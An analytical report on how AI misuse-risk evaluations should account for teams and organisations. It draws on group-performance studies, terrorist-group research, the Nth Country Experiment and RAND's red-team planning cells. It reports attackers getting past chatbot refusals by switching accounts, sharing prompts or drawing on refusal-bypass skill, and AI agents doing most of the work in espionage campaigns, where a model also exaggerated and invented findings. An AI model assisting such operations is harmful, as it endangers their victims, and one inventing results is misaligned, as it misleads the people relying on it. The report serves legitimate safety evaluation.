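
Going from one person to five multiplies the calculated chance of finishing by 24 without AI and by 18 with it. Most of the increase comes from the two stages that most individuals failed. Cell culture contributes little, since most individuals with AI could already do it.

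### Why the formula gets one person wrong

The formula in the bottom row underestimates success even for a team of one. It predicts that 1.2% of people without AI would complete all three tasks, but 6.6% did. With AI, it predicts 2.0%, but 5.2% did.

One reason is that the stages overlap. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the success rate for virus production already includes the difficulty of cell culture. Multiplying the two rates counts that difficulty twice. Removing cell culture from the product raises the predictions to 2.2% and 2.8%, which are still too low.

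The rest of the gap comes from differences between people. Some participants were more careful, able or persistent, and these qualities help with every task. Twenty-five of the 153 attended too few sessions to count as full participants, which would have hurt their results on every task. In the internet arm, five of the nine people who produced virus had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of all 76 people in that arm. One person's successes therefore tend to occur together, whereas the formula treats them as independent.

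Lorge and Solomon's second model avoids this problem by sorting people by which stages they can complete, then calculating how often a randomly assembled group has every stage covered. In their illustration of the husbands puzzle, 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four succeeds 61% of the time. In 48% of groups, at least one member can do both stages, and in another 13%, no one can do both but different members can each do one. The percentages were partly guesses, chosen to match Shaw's results, so they show that pooling could explain her data but not that it did.

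The Active Site trial's published results are enough to sort people into the same four categories without guessing. Everyone who produced virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so a team needs only someone who can clone and someone who can produce virus.

| | Internet | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at both cloning and virus production | 5 | 4 |
| Cloning but not virus production | 9 | 8 |
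| Virus production but not cloning | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 58 | 55 |
| **Total** | **76** | **77** |

A team's chance of success is 100%, minus the chance that no member can clone, minus the chance that no member can produce virus, plus the chance that no member can do either task, which has been subtracted twice. For one person, the results match the observed rates by construction.

| Team size | Internet | With AI | Uplift, in percentage points |
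|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.5% | −0.1 |
| 5 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 2.6 |

The uplift changes sign because the AI arm had more people who could do only one of the two tasks, and such people are useful in a team. This is a possibility, but the evidence is very weak, since only nine participants completed everything and a few different results could reverse it. The increase in success rate with team size is much larger and appears in both arms. On these figures, if people tested alone succeed about 5% of the time, a team of five could succeed nearly 40% of the time.

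Most of that increase doesn't require any division of labour. With AI, a team of five has a 23% chance of including someone who can do everything. Combining people with different skills adds another 16 percentage points, bringing the team's chance to 39%. If half of those combinations failed because members could not hand over their work properly, the team's chance would fall to 31%, but it would keep most of the advantage of having more people.

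### What pooling leaves out

The calculation leaves out the costs of coordination. Members have to explain what they have done, agree who does what, and trust results they did not produce. The calculation also assumes that a team is a random sample of the participants. Real groups often consist of friends or classmates with similar training, who are likely to have the same gaps. Adding a fifth person from the same course may therefore contribute little that the first four lacked.

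The formula can also underestimate a team's chances of success, because it uses the success rates of generalists and so leaves out the benefits of specialising. Each Active Site participant divided eight weeks among five tasks. In a team, one person could spend all eight weeks on cloning and might become much better at it than any participant did.

The tasks were also separate. The organisers gave participants who reached virus production the DNA they needed, so they did not have to use their own. Hong and colleagues note that nobody had to combine the steps into one workflow, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A team doing the whole project would need each person's output to work as the next person's input, which is harder than completing separate exercises. The 39% is therefore a rough estimate for these exercises, and we can infer little from it about a complete project.

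### Three standards of comparison

To say that a team did well, an evaluator needs a baseline, and at least three are reasonable. The first is the *average member*, the typical result of a person working alone. The second is the *best member*, the strongest result among the same number of people working alone. The third is a *nominal team*, a set of people who work separately and whose results the evaluator pools afterwards.

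The average member's performance is the easiest standard for a group to beat. On any disjunctive task, where one member's success is enough, five people will tend to outperform one even if they never speak, so beating the average is very weak evidence of teamwork. The best member's performance is a much harder standard because the evaluator usually identifies that person after seeing the results, while a real group has to work out whom to follow during the task.

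If a task has only one stage, the best member and the nominal team get the same result, because the nominal team succeeds whenever its best member does. They differ when the task has several stages, because the best member must complete every stage, whereas the nominal team gets credit if different people complete different ones. The Active Site figures for five people with AI show the size of this difference.

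| Standard | Success rate for a team of five to beat |
|---|---|
| Average member | 5.2% |
| Best member (someone completes everything) | 23.4% |
| Nominal team (someone completes each part) | 39.1% |

Suppose a real team of five succeeded 30% of the time. It would do almost six times as well as the average member and somewhat better than the best member, but worse than the nominal team. An evaluator who compared it with the average member could correctly report a large benefit from working in groups, while one who compared it with the nominal team could correctly report process loss.

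The group and the nominal team should also work the same number of hours, counting time the group spends in meetings. If five people work together for 156 hours each, a fair nominal team is five individuals who each work alone for 156 hours. An evaluator could instead give one person all 780 hours, which would take about nine months at the trial's pace. That is a useful test of whether one person can replace a group, but it doesn't measure whether the group works well together.

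Hoppe makes the same basic point in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, a thesis that tested Lorge and Solomon's formula in two experiments. A group can be superior even if its members don't help each other, so the pooled prediction is the baseline for judging whether interaction adds anything. For a threat assessment, though, the effect of group size still matters. A developer worried about a group of five needs to know what five people can do, regardless of whether their success comes from collaboration or from having one talented member.

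### Groups that beat their best member

Interaction sometimes helps a group achieve more than its members would alone. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave a code-breaking puzzle to individuals and to groups of two to five. Participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. The researchers counted how many trials they needed to solve the puzzle.

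Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. They also proposed more complex equations, which suggests that they found a better method as well as avoiding mistakes. This is a strong result because a group that followed its best member perfectly would only have matched the best individual.

Pairs did as well as two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of three, four and five did not differ from each other. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found something similar with puzzles in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Groups of three solved them better than pairs or individuals, and in a comparison with nominal groups they also beat the best individuals.

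The useful size of a team depends on how many different skills the task requires and how rare they are. Everyone in these experiments worked on one problem that needed one kind of reasoning, so a fourth person added little new. The results therefore don't show that three people are enough to simulate any larger group. In the Active Site calculation, going from three people to five raises the potential success rate with AI from 22% to 39%, because the extra people make it more likely that somebody can do each of two hard tasks.

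The puzzles also suit groups unusually well because feedback is immediate and exact, and a member who spots the answer can prove it to the others in a minute. In laboratory work, it can take days to find out that an idea was wrong.

### Does complexity favour groups?

Complicated tasks may suit groups best because there is more work to share, but they also need more coordination. To separate the two effects, researchers need a task they can make harder without changing anything else about it.

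In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked participants to assign imaginary students to rooms to get the highest total score, while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. Adding students, rooms and rules made the problem more complex. The same people did the task first alone and then in teams that communicated by text chat, according to *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment. The researchers could therefore compare each team of three with three people working separately.

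On the most complex version of the task, teams were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. They had no such advantage on simple versions. Efficiency here combines the quality of a solution with the time it took. *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the study, shows that the gain came from speed. As the tasks became more complex, the quality of the teams' solutions fell, but their speed more than made up for it.

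The study therefore supports a narrower claim than "groups are better at complex tasks". In an MIT Sloan article, Almaatouq advises managers to use a group when they want a workable solution to a complex problem in the least time, and independent problem solvers when the problem is simple. An attacker in a hurry might likewise prefer a group, but a patient one might do better to let people work separately and pick the best result.

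A smaller study, *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. In it, 85 people did a version of the same task, either alone or in groups of three over video calls. The easier problems had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the harder ones had eight students, six rooms and eight rules. The scores are shares of the maximum possible.

| | Easier problems | Harder problems |
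|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Working in a group | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Groups did better on the easier problems (p = 0.002) and worse on the harder ones, although the second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). One possible reason is that one member shared a screen on behalf of the group, which may have led the others to contribute less. In the earlier experiment, all the members of a team could move students between rooms at the same time.

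I would give the 2021 study more weight. Nederhand and colleagues had planned for 152 participants, compared groups with individuals rather than with nominal groups, and didn't measure how long people took. Each group condition also had only seven teams of three. The analysis appears to count the 21 participants as independent results, even though each team agreed on a single answer, so the reported p-values are probably too small. Still, the conflicting results suggest that who controls the screen might change whether a group gains or loses by working together.

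Time together may also matter. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared individuals with pairs on image classification tasks. On a complex task, identifying species, pairs gradually became faster and more accurate. On simpler tasks, individuals were already consistently correct, so a partner could add little. Task-relevant training helped both individuals and pairs. If pairs need practice to work well together, a single-session test will measure a new team when its performance is near its lowest.

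### Having the answer and using it

A group may contain all the knowledge it needs and still fail. Suppose five people each have a 40% chance of finding the right answer, and there is no way to check it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 92%. But if they decide by majority vote, they will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than one person deciding alone. Process loss therefore removes nearly two thirds of the group's potential.

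*The more the merrier?*, a study of strategic problems, found that large nominal groups may not be preferable when a problem is complex and its correct answer is hard to demonstrate. Extra people are most useful when they can easily verify a result. Much of the work in the Active Site trial was easy to verify. A machine counted living cells, and participants could send their DNA for sequencing and get the results within a day. A team doing the same work could use the sequencing results, rather than a vote, to decide whose DNA was correct.

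Even when the facts would settle a question, members may not share them. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read everything about the candidates, and most of these groups chose the best one. In others, the researchers divided the information so that each member's share pointed to the wrong candidate, but the group could identify the best one by combining what its members knew. Most of those groups chose the wrong candidate. Discussion tended to return to the facts that everyone already had.

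Specialisation creates this situation because it gives each member knowledge that the others lack. If the person who grows the cells knows why the last batch died but doesn't mention it, the person planning the next step will repeat the mistake. A test that gives every member the same briefing would not reveal this problem.

Planning can help a group use its members' expertise. In *Bringing in the Experts*, Woolley and colleagues (2008) studied four-person teams that had to work out a simulated terrorist plot from pieces of evidence. Only some teams included members who were strong in the abilities the task required. Separately, some teams received help planning how to combine their work. Teams with both expertise and planning help did best, and expertise without that help brought no such benefit. The task was closer to intelligence work than a number puzzle is, but the teams met only briefly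 and used evidence that the experimenters had prepared.

Recruiting specialists is not enough for an evaluator to represent a specialised group. A team of strangers with the right skills but no plan may do worse than its abilities suggest, and a developer who sees the poor result could underestimate a group whose members have already learned to work together.

### Where a lone-person test misleads most

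Testing people alone is likely to be a poor guide to what a group can do when the task has separate stages that need different skills and few people have all of them. It is a worse guide if the test reports only whether each person finished the whole task. In Active Site's AI arm, eight people succeeded at cloning but not virus production, and ten did the reverse. All eighteen count as failures on the main outcome, but a pair with one person from each category could cover the full sequence.

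How much a group helps also depends on how often individuals succeed alone. If most people can do a task alone, as with cell culture, a group can do little better. If only one person in ten or twenty can do it, adding people raises the chance of success several times over. If no one in a small sample succeeds, evaluators can't tell whether the task is beyond everyone's ability or whether a modest group would often complete it.

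Groups also gain more when they can check results objectively and work in parallel. Objective checks let them keep whichever attempt succeeds. Parallel work matters most when steps are slow, since five people can try five approaches in the time one person takes to try one. Both advantages shrink if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, or if each step depends on a detailed understanding of the last.

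A test of one person working alone will sometimes overstate what a group can do. A task that one person can hold in their head may take longer if they have to explain it to four others, and a task that every member must perform correctly becomes harder with each added member. Secrecy also gets harder to keep as members are added, but a test confined to technical work can miss this because its participants have nothing to hide.

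## What do real organisations show about the value of numbers and structure?

Members of violent groups have to avoid the police, informers and sometimes each other, so the history of these groups shows how teamwork holds up under pressures that no laboratory can safely reproduce. But people are not randomly assigned to large and small groups, so it is hard to tell whether organisation makes a group dangerous or groups that are already dangerous tend to become organised.

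### Larger groups kill more people

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, tried to explain why some terrorist organisations kill far more people than others. They used data from the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism's Terrorism Knowledge Base and fitted a negative binomial model, a type of regression for counts, such as deaths, that are low in most cases and very high in a few. An organisation's size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups were important predictors of its lethality, while its age, state sponsorship and the characteristics of its host country were not.

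The result for age counts slightly against the idea that continuity makes groups dangerous, since older groups have had longer to learn. But age is a poor measure of experience, because a group can exist for decades and do very little.

Zhang cites this study as evidence that size and connectedness are linked to operational success as well as to lethality. But the outcome it modelled was lethality, which depends on whether a group wants to kill as well as whether it can. Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak*, found that larger groups and groups with more allies were more likely to kill at all. Leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than religious ones. A group that sabotages property without killing anyone may still be very capable.

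### Four structures and what they cost

A group's size and alliances reveal little about who does what inside it. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, classified groups by whether they had leaders, specialised functions and a central command. The groups fell into four patterns, and Zhang later based his organisational tiers on them.

| Structure | Leader or council | Specialised functions | Central command | Example |
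|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | No | No | Earth Liberation Front |
| All-channel | Yes | No | No | Abu Sayyaf Group |
| Hub-spoke | Yes | Yes | No | Al-Qaeda before 2001 |
| Bureaucracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hezbollah |

A group counted as having specialised functions if it had even one separate department or cell for a particular job, such as a political wing or a communications department. A group could therefore qualify without any technical experts, so the data don't show how common teams of technical specialists are.

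Kilberg's analysis covers 246 groups that were active between 1970 and 2007 and had each carried out at least ten attacks. The abstract mentions 254 groups, the number that Zhang repeats.

Kilberg studied why groups adopt the structures they do, and safety explains much of it. A hierarchy is efficient, but it gives the authorities a clear target. French soldiers, for example, mapped and then dismantled the pyramid of cells used by the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. Terrorist groups were more often loosely organised in rich, free and long-established states. In poor and unstable states they were more often bureaucracies, perhaps because the police were less of a threat. Groups with a state sponsor also leaned strongly towards bureaucracy. Other things being equal, the ratio of market groups to bureaucracies was about 87% lower among them than among groups without a state sponsor.

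Al-Qaeda seems to have moved the same way under pressure. Kilberg classifies it as hub-spoke before the September 2001 attacks and all-channel afterwards, so by this coding it lost its specialised functions.

These findings do not show that specialised groups achieve more, because structure is the outcome variable in the model. The closest evidence on capability is that groups that aimed more of their first-year attacks at the police or the military were less likely to have a market structure. Kilberg suggests that such targets require more coordination. The number of first-year attacks had no statistically significant association with any structure, although Kilberg also links a fast pace of operations to centralised groups.

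### Do organised groups succeed, or do successful groups organise?

If group size and deaths are correlated, either could cause the other. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience. They explain this with a feedback loop in which attacks help a group grow and the larger group then attacks more.

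They also found that the severity of an attack did not depend on the group's size or experience. Larger groups killed more people because they attacked more often. An evaluator of AI misuse usually wants to know whether a group could complete one very difficult project, and frequent, fairly simple attacks are little evidence of that. Deaths per attack are a crude measure of difficulty, but these results don't support the idea that large groups carry out more sophisticated attacks.

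The ten-attack threshold in Kilberg's data creates another problem because it excludes groups that failed early. Suppose 100 centralised groups and 100 loose networks form in the same country, and the police break up 80 of the centralised groups but only 40 of the networks before their tenth attack. The dataset would then contain 20 centralised groups and 60 networks. Even if those 20 groups were more capable on average than the 60 networks, centralising might still have been a bad choice for most of the groups that tried it.

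Comparisons between groups and lone attackers also give mixed results. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2017), by the political scientist Brian Phillips, compared the two across developed countries. Groups were generally deadlier, but lone attackers were deadlier in the United States. Phillips argues that this is because strong counterterrorism hampers groups more than individuals, which fits Kilberg's finding about rich states. Data on completed attacks may therefore omit many group plots that would have been deadly if the police had not stopped them.

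So the advantage of having more people seems to depend on how much a group has to hide. It may also be larger for technical projects than for the shootings and bombings that make up most of these data, since one person can carry out a shooting without anyone else's expertise.

### Secrecy, loyalty and poor management

Covert weapons programmes are a closer match for difficult technical work, and their record makes organisations look less effective. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, studied state and terrorist programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), partly by interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that large investments often produced disappointing results. Secrecy, compartmentalisation and poor management hampered the programmes by keeping people from building on each other's knowledge.

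A *compartment* is a rule that members may know only what their own job requires. It limits the damage if one of them talks to the police, but it also limits what colleagues can learn, which is a process loss the group deliberately imposes on itself.

Zhang uses the same book to make a narrower point, that a lack of tacit knowledge held weapons programmes back. He discusses this under prior domain knowledge, while his section on organisational capacity lists only the advantages of being larger and more structured. But people often pick up tacit knowledge by working next to someone who has it, so a group's rules about who may talk to whom affect how far it spreads. An evaluator who follows the taxonomy could easily describe a team's specialists but omit the rules that keep them apart.

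Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a well-resourced group that killed far fewer people than its leaders wanted. It had a great deal of money, thousands of followers and members with scientific training. In 1995 it released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and interviewed former senior members. They concluded in 2011 that the cult's hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but distorted how members developed and assessed them. One likely reason is that a follower who believes the leader is infallible has little incentive to report that the leader's project isn't working.

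Aum's history is good evidence that the cult achieved less than its money and staff should have allowed. It doesn't show that a single person would have done better, because the cult kept going through failures that would probably have exhausted one person's savings or patience. It is therefore weak evidence about how the cult compares with a lone attacker, which is the comparison that matters for judging tests of lone participants.

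### An espionage group that delegated to AI

Recent cases show how groups divide work between people and AI models. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

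People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided what stolen data to keep. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours on a sequence of tasks, while the human operator spent only two to ten minutes on it.

Anthropic reports that the model kept track of its work across sessions spanning several days and wrote detailed records, so one operator could take over from another or restart after an interruption. The group then seems to have handed its access to additional teams. Software was therefore doing some of the record-keeping that Zhang associates with his highest organisational tier. Anthropic doesn't give the number of people involved or the length of the whole campaign.

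The 80 to 90% figure measures the model's share of the work, not uplift. A state-sponsored group might have reached the same targets more slowly with its own hackers, and there was no control arm to show what it would have achieved without the model. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. The account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company could see only how the group used Claude.

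### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published an unusually detailed study of AI use inside a terrorist organisation. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

They told her that both of the group's main factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Members of these units questioned commercial chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, but passed questions up the chain of command and received answers.

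The units grew out of repeated training sessions that foreign operatives held for the faction aligned with Islamic State between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together some 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. When a model refused a request, trained users could ask the outside trainers for help or move to another account. Asal and Rethemeyer linked such ties to outside groups to lethality, and a test that kept a team isolated would miss them.

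Former members credited AI with practical gains, including better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure the size of these gains, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, she says the step-by-step instructions and the ability to ask specific questions were new. Jihadists already had the internet and experienced commanders, which would belong in the control arm of an uplift study.

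All of this depends on the memories of former members, some of whom may exaggerate or know only part of the story. Juelich had worked on the case for almost a decade, which probably helped her judge what they said. A terrorism scholar at Leiden University also says the interviews support his own research, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by MCAC, a Maryland state agency. The evidence that the group organised its AI use is therefore fairly good, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much that use helped.

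CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is more sceptical. It predicts that AI's influence on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and warns that worst-case speculation often replaces demonstrated use. The Cambridge interviews describe demonstrated use, but the gains they report would also fit a cumulative effect.

Looser networks also share what they know about AI. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism (not the Chinese AI company), told DW that extremists exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Someone who intends to attack alone can therefore get some of the benefits of a group, whereas the Active Site trial blocked participants from messaging anyone or posting on forums.

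### When one attacker looks like a team

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* (2026) reports that in several of the cyber cases, multi-agent AI systems did the hands-on work while people mostly chose targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one theft, attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, a China-based actor used Claude on three parallel tracks of a weapons project. Parallel work is one of the properties that Zhang attributes only to institutions of a hundred people or more.

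Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in these cases by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of the harm. But nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, so the comparison is an informed judgement. The company also chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers can't infer from them how often attackers succeed.

*Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that individual operators were among those running these campaigns, which would previously have required a team of highly skilled specialists. Google's threat researchers describe a similar case, in which a financially motivated attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, at a speed and scale that ITPro associates with larger groups. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Google drew partly on its subsidiary Mandiant's investigations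 of real break-ins, so this evidence doesn't come only from watching how people use a chatbot.

CyberScoop (2026) takes the Anthropic report to mean that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The published cases can't support such a broad claim, because they cover notable attacks and leave out the lone criminals who tried the same thing and failed. Threat researchers also use "actor" for either one person or a whole gang, so the number of people behind an attack is often unknown.

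Still, if one person can direct several agents that specialise, keep records and work in parallel, counting people is not enough to describe how organised an attacker is. An evaluator would also have to specify how many agents the participants may run and whether those agents can share their work.

### What a realistic test should copy

A test that represents an organised group should include what makes organisation useful: members with different skills, enough time to use them, and a way to pass work on. It should also reflect who in the group uses the model. If all five participants have their own chatbot, the team doesn't resemble Boko Haram, where trained specialists asked the questions and other people acted on the answers. With that arrangement, the people who use the model best are the ones using it, but details may get lost before they reach the person doing the work. Juelich wants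 AI systems tested against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

The frictions of working in a group are easier to forget, because five cooperative volunteers recruited for a study will talk freely and trust each other. Real groups lose members, sometimes without warning, and a replacement may have only the former member's notes. Dividing a group into compartments keeps useful facts from the people who need them. Leaders may choose a loyal amateur over an expert whose loyalty they doubt, and members may hide bad news to protect themselves. An evaluator can imitate some of this by restricting who may talk to whom or replacing a participant halfway through. Fear of arrest is much harder to imitate, and an ethical test would make only a limited attempt to do so.

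How much friction a test should include depends on the adversary. A state-sponsored team with salaries and an office may need few of these restrictions, while a cell in a country with effective police would need many. Imposing Aum's problems on every team would underestimate a well-run programme, and leaving them out would overestimate a hunted cell. The historical record is also biased, because researchers learn most about groups whose members were caught or left and talked. A test modelled only on those groups may include more mistakes than the most capable groups make.

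## What have tests with teams found so far?

Few published misuse tests have put people in teams, and the longest of them had nothing to do with AI.

### Three physicists and the open literature

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. The exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment because American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would next acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the few declassified records.

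David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a permanent job at the laboratory. They worked part-time, so the project took only about three person-years of work over almost three years. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for technical help, as long as the help relied on public information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression.

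The physicists considered their final design credible without a test explosion. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told government audiences that the experiment had succeeded.

The quality of the design is harder to establish. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the readable parts of Livermore's review are critical. The reviewers' calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures, and they thought its confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Most of the rest of the review is blacked out. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying privately that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence that the design was a success, though it may have been one. The government has since released Frank's statement that the experiment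 succeeded, but not the evidence behind it.

If Frank was right, the experiment shows that three able physicists with a good library could design a working weapon. A single success doesn't show how often similar teams would succeed, because a team with a one-in-ten chance will sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Livermore would have learned even less if the team had failed, since different physicists, or the same ones with another year, might have succeeded.

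The experiment also can't show what teamwork added. The work took three person-years spread over almost three calendar years, so one physicist working full-time could have put in about the same hours over the same period. Wellerstein mentions two other paper designs, by John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow in the 1970s, that drew similar criticism. Each is known as one man's work, but without a public assessment of the Livermore design, nobody can say whether the team did better.

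The experiment tested what a team could do with public sources. It did not measure uplift, because Livermore had no second team working with fewer or more sources.

The participants were also unusual stand-ins for a foreign weapons programme. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They chose the harder of two approaches partly because it was a more interesting problem. Livermore's reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Volunteers in an AI misuse test may also work on whatever interests them, when a real attacker would take the easiest route.

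The project survived a member leaving halfway through, probably helped by Selden and Pipkorn having overlapped for at least nine months. Such handovers are still rare in misuse tests, and none of the AI tests below reports a comparable one. The experiment covered only the bomb's design. The team's report assumed that the facilities for producing the bomb's material would employ several hundred people, so a state seeking a bomb would have needed a large organisation even with a perfect design.

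### RAND's three-person cells

The most thorough test of teams using AI comes from RAND. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 15 teams of three played non-state attackers. Each team, which RAND called a cell, wrote a plan for a biological attack but did no laboratory work.

Each cell had seven calendar weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, so a cell had at most 240 person-hours. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each cell include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew how to use language models, but they don't describe any rule that kept members to particular jobs.

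The main experiment had 12 cells and four scenarios. The imagined attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random. It didn't name the models, to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products.

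At most, each three-person cell resembled a small planning staff inside a cult or military company. It had no superiors to persuade and no colleagues who would have to carry out the plan.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements and then scored the plans again. RAND combined the average biology and security scores into a *viability score* by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

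RAND's viability score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven plans. One cell scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, giving it a viability score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would be 2.88. RAND was therefore treating planning as close to a conjunctive task, since excellent operations could not make up for very poor biology. The cell got the biology wrong and built its operational plan on the mistake, although RAND's guidelines called for at least one member with biology experience.

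These are the viability scores for the 12 main cells.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

On average, cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than cells without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Neither model made a significant difference when analysed separately. Every plan had flaws serious enough that the experts scored it below 7, where the satisfactory range starts.

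The study had so few cells that it could have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues say it could have detected a difference of about one point. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published figures, runs from 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Even at the top of that range, the average plan with AI would have scored about 4.3, where 4 means a plan with multiple flaws.

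With only four cells in each arm, a single cell can also shift the average noticeably. In scenario 4, the internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score in the control arm. Without scenario 4, the cells with AI score almost 0.6 points lower than the control cells, instead of 0.2, which is still a small difference for a sample this size.

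Interviews and chat logs suggest why the models didn't help more. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells using it complained about this. LLM B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and needed checking, which took time. One cell using LLM B said it had got the information it needed, then received the lowest score of the 12. Because the study tested the models together with their safeguards, it can't show what the cells would have done with the same models without refusals.

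The study used models available in the summer of 2023, so its null result doesn't show what a team could do with a model from 2026. Its design is still useful because it gave real teams several weeks and included a control arm.

### Who was in the cell

RAND added three cells to scenario 3. Two "crimson" cells had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The researchers created the third, a "black" cell, after seeing other cells struggle to get useful answers. Its members were very experienced with language models, including ways of getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations.

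| Cell in scenario 3 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | None | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | None | None | 5.24 |

Three cells used LLM B on the same scenario, but their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. That four-point gap is 18 times the average difference between cells with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues warn that differences in cell members' approach, background, skills and focus probably caused much more variation than access to AI did. They recommend using more cells with more similar skills.

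The black cell's score of 5.24 was the highest of all 15, but it isn't quite comparable with the others. The cell started and finished late, and only four experts scored its plan. Those experts also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' average scores by more than half a point. If the black cell's score had fallen by as much, the cell would probably still have come second.

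RAND traced this success to careful reading of scientific papers. The cell's skill at getting past refusals made no apparent difference, and the cell didn't rely on the model for the central parts of its plan. The best score in the study came from a team that lacked two of the three kinds of experience RAND had recommended. This suggests that diligence can matter as much as experience, though a single cell can't show that the recommended mix is unnecessary.

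The extra cells can't be used to estimate uplift, because no crimson or black cell worked with only the internet. The crimson cells may have done badly because they lacked knowledge that the model didn't supply, or they may have done even worse without the model. To measure how AI affects weak teams as well as strong ones, an evaluator has to include both kinds in the arm with the model and in the internet-only arm.

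### What critics made of it

Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND's study had too few data points for its finding of no significant difference to mean much, and that other researchers couldn't properly compare results without knowing which models RAND had used. He also objected to the claim that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, because the exercise tested only planning.

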